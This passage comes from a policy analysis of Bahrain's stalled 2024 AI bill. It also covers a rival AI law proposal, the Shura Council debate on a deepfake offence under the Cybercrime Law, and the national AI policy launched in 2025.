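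The bank is easier to hold responsible. Under Articles 12 and 13, it may send personal data abroad only if the data protection authority has approved the destination country or permitted the transfer, or if an exception applies, such as the customer's consent. An unlawful transfer is punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of BD1,000 to BD20,000, or both. This gives Bahrain some influence over foreign services through their local business customers, but none over services that deal directly with the public.

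Lawmakers could widen the bill by copying the scope of the 2018 law, or go further and cover any AI service offered to people in Bahrain. The Daily Tribune's report on the submission describes the proposal as covering activities "within Bahrain's jurisdiction", which might already include work that a foreign company does on Bahraini servers. Albinmohamed's case for joint Gulf action is strongest on enforcement, because a wider scope would not give Bahrain the means to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the country.

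### A licensing body or a sandbox

Darwish reports no direct government objection to the AI Unit or to licences. The government wanted specialised bodies to work out the details of AI policy, which such a unit could do. Its argument about overlap is still relevant to the licensing scheme, because Bahrain already requires permission for some risky uses of data. Article 15 of the Personal Data Protection Law requires a company to get written authorisation before it uses biometric data to verify identity, links data files that different controllers hold for different purposes, or records video for surveillance. The data protection authority must decide within 30 days, and an application it has not answered by then is treated as refused.

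Those permissions depend on what a company does with personal data, so they would not cover a warehouse robot that used none. The bill would fill this gap, but it goes much further by requiring a licence to develop any AI system, even a harmless one. That could push a small Bahraini developer to move abroad and serve the same customers without a licence, which would defeat Al Shehabi's aim of attracting companies. Requiring licences only for high-risk systems would address the danger with less burden on developers, and health or transport regulators might be able to issue them without a new unit.

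A regulator would also have to run the sandbox, choosing the companies, setting limits on each test and stopping any that became dangerous. A 2018 law in the United Arab Emirates combined this kind of trial with licensing. According to Al-Khalifa, the country's Cabinet can grant interim licences to innovative projects that no legislation covers, including those that use AI, and can temporarily exempt them from federal laws. Bahrain has some experience of trials, having piloted the World Economic Forum's guidelines on government purchases of AI in 2019. Darwish does not report who would run the proposed sandbox or carry out the technical studies, or when either would begin.

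Al Zayed's point about the speed of change supports the government's preference for testing first, since detailed rules could soon be out of date. But the bill leaves much of the detail to ministers, who could update their rules without returning to parliament. Waiting would also delay action on deliberate abuse, such as faking a minister's speech. A sandbox would not address this, because only companies that want a regulator's approval would enter one. Bahrain could punish such abuse now while it tested driverless cars and medical software under supervision.

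The government's claim that most countries relied on general policies matches Al-Khalifa's account of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Europe had already begun moving towards binding rules. Janahi notes that the European Commission proposed an AI regulation in April 2021. In an undated report, Al Zayed told Gulf Daily News that Bahrain was planning an AI law that would draw on the European framework and an Arab model law. She did not present this as an answer to the government's letter, and no public reply from any of the sponsors is known. Al Shehabi later led a narrower proposal to add deepfakes to the Cybercrime Law, which met the same objection. Gulf Daily News reported that a Shura committee had advised rejecting it because existing legislation was sufficient.

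## What has happened to the bill, and the alternatives pursued since

The bill appears to have made no progress since it reached the Council of Representatives in late 2024. There is no public sign that a committee there has reported on it, that members have voted on it, or that anyone has withdrawn or replaced it. Since then, an elected member has proposed a rival AI law, and four of the bill's original sponsors have tried to get a narrower measure on deepfakes through the Shura Council. The government has also launched an AI policy that needed no new law.

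### The bill's status in December 2026

The Inter-Parliamentary Union lists the bill as under review in the Council of Representatives, but this status may be out of date. The Union last updated its register on 25 May 2026 and did not change Bahrain's entry that month. The entry includes an event from November 2025, so someone revised it then or later, though perhaps without checking the older sentence about the bill. The Kingdom of Bahrain's readiness assessment of 12 November 2025 still described the bill, which suggests that the government had not formally dropped it.

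The elected chamber has therefore had the bill for about two years. The government's letter gave members a reason to wait, since better definitions and a wider scope would require redrafting the bill. Members may also have put other bills first.

General AI laws have moved slowly elsewhere too. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, Brazil's Senate approved a general AI bill in December 2024, and the lower house was still holding hearings on AI regulation after June 2025. Some countries have passed narrower measures first. Colombia increased its penalties for AI-based identity fraud in July 2025 while several general AI bills were still under discussion, and Algeria strengthened its cybercrime law in April 2024 before finishing a broader draft on AI.

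The King has postponed the end of the legislative term, which could otherwise have complicated the bill's progress. The Daily Tribune reported that Royal Order No. 13 of 2026 extended the sixth term of both chambers by a year, citing "necessity under the current circumstances and their effects". According to Gulf Daily News' *Legislative term is extended by a year*, the order relies on Article 58 of the constitution and adds a one-year fifth session from 12 December 2026.

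The Bahraini daily Al-Watan reported that the King had already opened the fifth session on 11 October, so the December date is probably when the original term would have ended. The extension keeps the current chambers in place until about December 2027, unless the term ends early.

Members' proposals normally lapse at the end of a term, but it is unclear whether a bill the government has already drafted would lapse too. The bill still has to pass both chambers to become law before the term ends. The fourth session closed on 12 May 2026, according to Gulf Daily News. If the fifth closes at a similar time of year, the chambers have about five months left to pass a text they have not yet debated article by article.

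### A rival law from the elected chamber

Mohammed Al Ahmed, a member of the Council of Representatives, has proposed a separate AI law. The main account of his proposal, The Daily Tribune's *10-year jail term for ‘misusing’ AI*, is undated but appears to be from 2025. Al Ahmed argued that Bahrain urgently needed rules because it had no laws covering AI. No such law was in force, but the 38-article bill was probably already before the same chamber.

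The two texts have a similar structure, with a state regulator, licences and criminal penalties, but Al Ahmed's would give the state more control.

| | The 2024 bill | Al Ahmed's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | AI Unit, in a ministry to be named later | National Centre for Artificial Intelligence, under the Interior Ministry |
| Permission | Licence to program, process, develop or sell AI | Licence for developers and service providers, and approval of each system before release |
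| Decisions AI may not make alone | Those about life, personal freedom or bodily integrity | Those affecting people's rights, particularly in law, health and finance |
| Main prison terms reported | Up to three years for deception; at least three for incitement or terrorism | Up to five years for spreading falsehoods, tampering with data or helping online crime; up to ten for the gravest offences |

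Requiring approval for each system could solve one problem the government found in the 2024 bill. If "release" includes offering a service to people in Bahrain, a foreign company would need approval for its chatbot even if it had no office there. However, the requirement would be burdensome. Companies change AI products often, and The Daily Tribune does not say whether an update would need a new approval.

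Al Ahmed's rule on human oversight is also broader. Under it, a bank could not leave a loan decision entirely to software if the decision affected the customer's rights. The 2024 bill would allow that, although the Personal Data Protection Law lets some customers demand a reconsideration.

The penalties are harder to defend. Breaching data protection and transparency rules would bring fines of BD1,000 to BD5,000. Reckless or careless use of AI that caused death or serious environmental damage could lead to prison or a fine. Harsher sentences would apply to deliberate fraud, invasion of privacy, financial crime and "other breaches identified by regulators". The last category could let officials decide which acts deserve a heavier sentence, so developers might not be able to tell from the law alone which acts those are.

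The National Centre could also amend legal standards as technology changed, which would help with Al Zayed's concern that AI develops faster than legislation. It would also give a body under the Interior Ministry a power that parliament normally keeps for itself.

The government could repeat its objection about overlap, which would be at least as strong this time. The Cybercrime Law already punishes fraud and data tampering, and its maximum sentence for falsifying a government body's data is also ten years.

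The elected chamber's legislative and legal affairs committee was due to discuss the proposal when The Daily Tribune reported on it, and there is no public sign of a later step. Even if the chamber accepted it, the government would still have to draft it as a bill, a stage the 2024 text has already passed.

### A deepfake offence in the Cybercrime Law

In November 2025 five Shura members proposed adding an article on deepfakes, Article 10 bis, after Article 10 of the Cybercrime Law. The Daily Tribune's *Deepfake creators face jail, hefty fines* named the sponsors as Al Shehabi, Fakhro, Hassan, Al Zayed and Khalid Al Maskati. The first four had also sponsored the 2024 proposal. They may have concluded that the larger bill would not pass soon, or wanted to fill one gap while they waited.

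The proposal submitted in November 2025 is the same one the Council debated in February 2026. Reports of both give the same article number and fines, and all but one list the same sponsors. The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Moves to Criminalize AI Misuse in Deepfake and Defamation Cases* lists "Ali Al Shuwakhi" and "Khalid Al Musallam" in place of Al Shehabi and Al Maskati, which looks like a transcription error. The Council had not approved the proposal in 2025, since in February 2026 it was still considering whether to take it up.

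Article 10 bis would punish people who use information technology to make or falsify audio or video that exposes others to contempt or punishment, violates their honour, damages a family's reputation or serves an unlawful purpose. The penalty would be prison, a fine of BD3,000 to BD10,000, or both. The fines are lower than the BD5,000 to BD20,000 reported for deception in the 2024 proposal. The offence is narrower than the earlier ban on editing someone's image without consent, because it would not cover harmless retouching.

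Reports differ on when the crime would be complete. Both accounts of the submission describe making a fake "with intent" to circulate it, while the Daily Tribune's *Deepfake Offence Proposal Returned for Further Study* describes making and then sharing it. The first version would let police act against someone who had prepared a fake but not yet posted it, and the second would not.

#### The case against a new offence

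The Shura Council's foreign affairs, defence and national security committee advised members to reject the proposal. Its chairman, Ali Al Rumaihi, told Gulf Daily News that there was "no legislative vacuum". In his view, the Penal Code already covered defamation, false attribution and invasion of privacy, and Article 23 of the Cybercrime Law extended those offences to acts committed with a computer. He thought the law should punish harmful acts whatever technology people used, and that any new rule belonged in the Penal Code.

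The Interior Ministry had recorded no separate deepfake cases. It warned that methods of detecting deepfakes were too uncertain to prove a crime, especially in complex videos, and that a new offence would require more specialists and forensic checks.

The sponsors replied in the debate of 22 February 2026. According to Gulf Daily News, Fakhro argued that the Penal Code articles dealt with privacy violations involving real acts, whereas deepfakes show events that never happened. He also cited the Council's legal advisers, who had found an urgent need for the measure and no constitutional problem. Al Shehabi thought it made no sense to wait for the first victim, and mentioned a US$35 million theft in the United Arab Emirates that involved voice-changing technology. Al Zayed wanted penalties for people who knowingly share defamatory content as well.

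Fakhro's argument is only partly right. When the Interior Ministry repeated its objections later in the year, it cited Article 370 of the Penal Code, which expressly covers fakes. The ministry said the article punishes preparing or passing on a fake conversation, picture or film of a person in an indecent situation, the Bahraini daily Akhbar Al-Khaleej reported on 6 November 2026. The Justice Ministry added that a 2025 amendment to the Penal Code, Law No. 25, had dealt with violations of private life.

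A few examples show how much would remain for Article 10 bis to do:

- **A fake sexual video of a private person.** Article 370 covers this, on the Interior Ministry's account, so a new offence would add little.
- **A fake video of a shopkeeper admitting to selling spoiled food.** The Penal Code's articles on defamation and insult probably cover it. The ministry described them as protecting people from contempt and families from damage to their reputation, which is close to the wording of the proposal.
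- **A cloned voice that tricks a bank into sending money.** The Cybercrime Law already punishes fraud by manipulating data. Al Shehabi's example from the Emirates is therefore weak support for the change.
- **A fake video of a minister announcing a curfew.** This may be neither defamatory nor indecent, so existing law is least certain here. Article 10 bis would apply if the video served "an unlawful purpose", but a prosecutor would still have to show what made the purpose unlawful.

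The ministries therefore have a good case on most of the harms that the sponsors described, but their argument about proof is weaker. A prosecutor who relies on the wording about fakes in Article 370 must also show that the film is fake, so uncertain detection is a problem under existing law too. Existing law does offer some ways to avoid this problem. According to the ministry, Article 370 also punishes publishing news or comments about someone's private life, even true ones, if they could harm that person, so a court applying that part of the article might not need to decide whether a recording was genuine.

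#### Back to committee

The Council postponed a decision by sending the proposal back to the committee. Of the 35 members present, 32 voted to send it back, Ibtisam Al Dallal voted against, and two did not vote. Gulf Daily News took the result as a sign of strong support for the proposal, and several members spoke in favour of it. But members who wanted better wording could also vote for a second look without accepting a new offence. Al Shehabi asked them only to let the idea "enter the legislative cycle" so that the government could study it.

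The committee did not finish studying Article 10 bis before the summer. *«الشورى» يستعرض 8 اقتراحات بقوانين في مجالات «السياحة الصحية» و«الطاقة المتجددة»* (Akhbar Al-Khaleej, June 2026) listed it among three proposals that committees were still studying and would bring back in the next session. The Council had considered eight proposals from members during the session and sent four of them to the government.

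By November the proposal was back on the agenda, again with poor prospects. Gulf Daily News' *Vote set on law to criminalise misuse of deepfake technology* (2026) reported on 6 November that it faced rejection. The Interior Ministry told the committee that it shared the sponsors' aims but thought a second set of offences would make it harder to tell which article applied to a case. Approval would only send the proposal to the government, whose ministries oppose it.

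### The national AI policy

The government has meanwhile pursued the general policy approach it prefers. On 27 July 2025 the Information & eGovernment Authority launched the National Policy for the Use of Artificial Intelligence, under the direction of the Interior Minister, who chairs the ministerial committee for information technology. The policy's four parts are compliance with the law, the use and adoption of AI, public education, and cooperation within Bahrain and abroad.

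It relies on existing rules, chiefly the Personal Data Protection Law, a law protecting state information and documents, and the government's open data policy. The government had recommended a similar approach in its letter to the elected chamber.

The policy is mainly for officials who develop and run digital services, though the authority also intends it for legislators, researchers and the public. A ministry that builds a chatbot for citizens would have to consider the policy. A private developer seems to get guidance at most, since the authority mentioned no licences, fines or new right to compensation in its announcement. Nor did it mention a regulatory sandbox, which the government had suggested. The authority also runs workshops for civil servants on AI in health care, education and public services.

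At the same time Bahrain adopted the ethics manual issued by a ministerial committee of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the Gulf states' regional organisation. The manual's principles include human autonomy, safety, fairness, privacy, and respect for Islamic principles and Gulf identity. Several of these resemble the general conditions in the 2024 bill. Someone who broke the bill's conditions could lose a licence or pay a fine, whereas the announcement describes the manual only as guidance.

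### Whether the statements of 2026 concern the same bill

Shura members spoke several times in 2026 about an AI law for Bahrain without making clear which bill they meant. The clearest statement, from Al Zayed in July, is most likely about the 2024 bill or a revised version of it. The others are too vague to show whether the government has started a new bill.

Al Zayed told Al-Bilad on 23 July that a bill "regulating AI technologies and systems" had a chapter on penalties, including warnings, administrative fines that rise with the severity of the violation, withdrawal of licences, and criminal punishments. The 2024 proposal, which Al Zayed co-sponsored, has the same sequence of measures. She also used the Arabic word for a bill, which fits a text the government has already drafted. Al Ahmed's text was still a member's proposal when The Daily Tribune described it, and the newspaper mentioned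 neither warnings nor withdrawal of licences.

In the accounts from 2024, the daily fines rise when someone repeats a violation within three years, but Al Zayed linked the increase to the seriousness of the violation. The government may have changed the rule when it drafted the bill, or she may have been summarising loosely.

There is also no sign that Shura members had introduced a new proposal. Akhbar Al-Khaleej's review of the session that ended in May names seven of the eight proposals members made, and none of those seven is a general AI law. Sponsors withdrew the eighth. A new text could still have come from the government or the elected chamber.

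Other statements suggest new drafting. In February, Al Rumaihi said that Bahrain was "currently preparing comprehensive legislation" on AI and gave this as a reason to reject Article 10 bis. During the debate a few days later, according to Gulf Daily News, he said only that such a law might be under consideration. Both are odd descriptions of a bill that had been before the other chamber for more than a year, unless the government was rewriting it. His argument also carried a risk for the sponsors, because Bahrain would have neither law if the Council rejected the deepfake offence in expectation of a general law that then stalled.

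In June, Al Zayed told Gulf Daily News that Bahrain was planning an AI law based on the European framework and an Arab model law, a template for Arab states to adapt. She said the planned law would make the use of AI responsible, safe and transparent, and strengthen confidence in democratic institutions. The European Union's AI Act sets rules according to the risk a system poses. The 2024 proposal instead requires a licence for AI development in general and seems to leave the definition of high-risk systems to later by-laws. Following the European model closely would therefore require substantial changes to the 2024 text.

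Al Zayed's two statements, made about a month apart, are easiest to reconcile if officials were revising the 2024 bill with foreign models in mind, though there may instead have been a separate government draft. Parliament was in recess in both months, so neither statement is evidence that a chamber was working on the text then.

The last report, Gulf Daily News' *AI legislation ‘must keep pace with technological changes’* (2026), adds little. Its photo caption reads "new law under debate by Bahrain's legislators", but the article opens with a suggestion that Bahrain "could look into" experience abroad to build a flexible legal framework. It appeared on 11 October, the day the King opened the new session, so "under debate" is very unlikely to refer to a floor debate in that session. A few days earlier, Bahrain's parliamentary delegation had signed a funding agreement with the Inter-Parliamentary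 Union on AI legislation and oversight, according to Gulf Daily News' *Bahrain Parliamentary Division delegation, IPU sign funding agreement on AI legislation* (2026).
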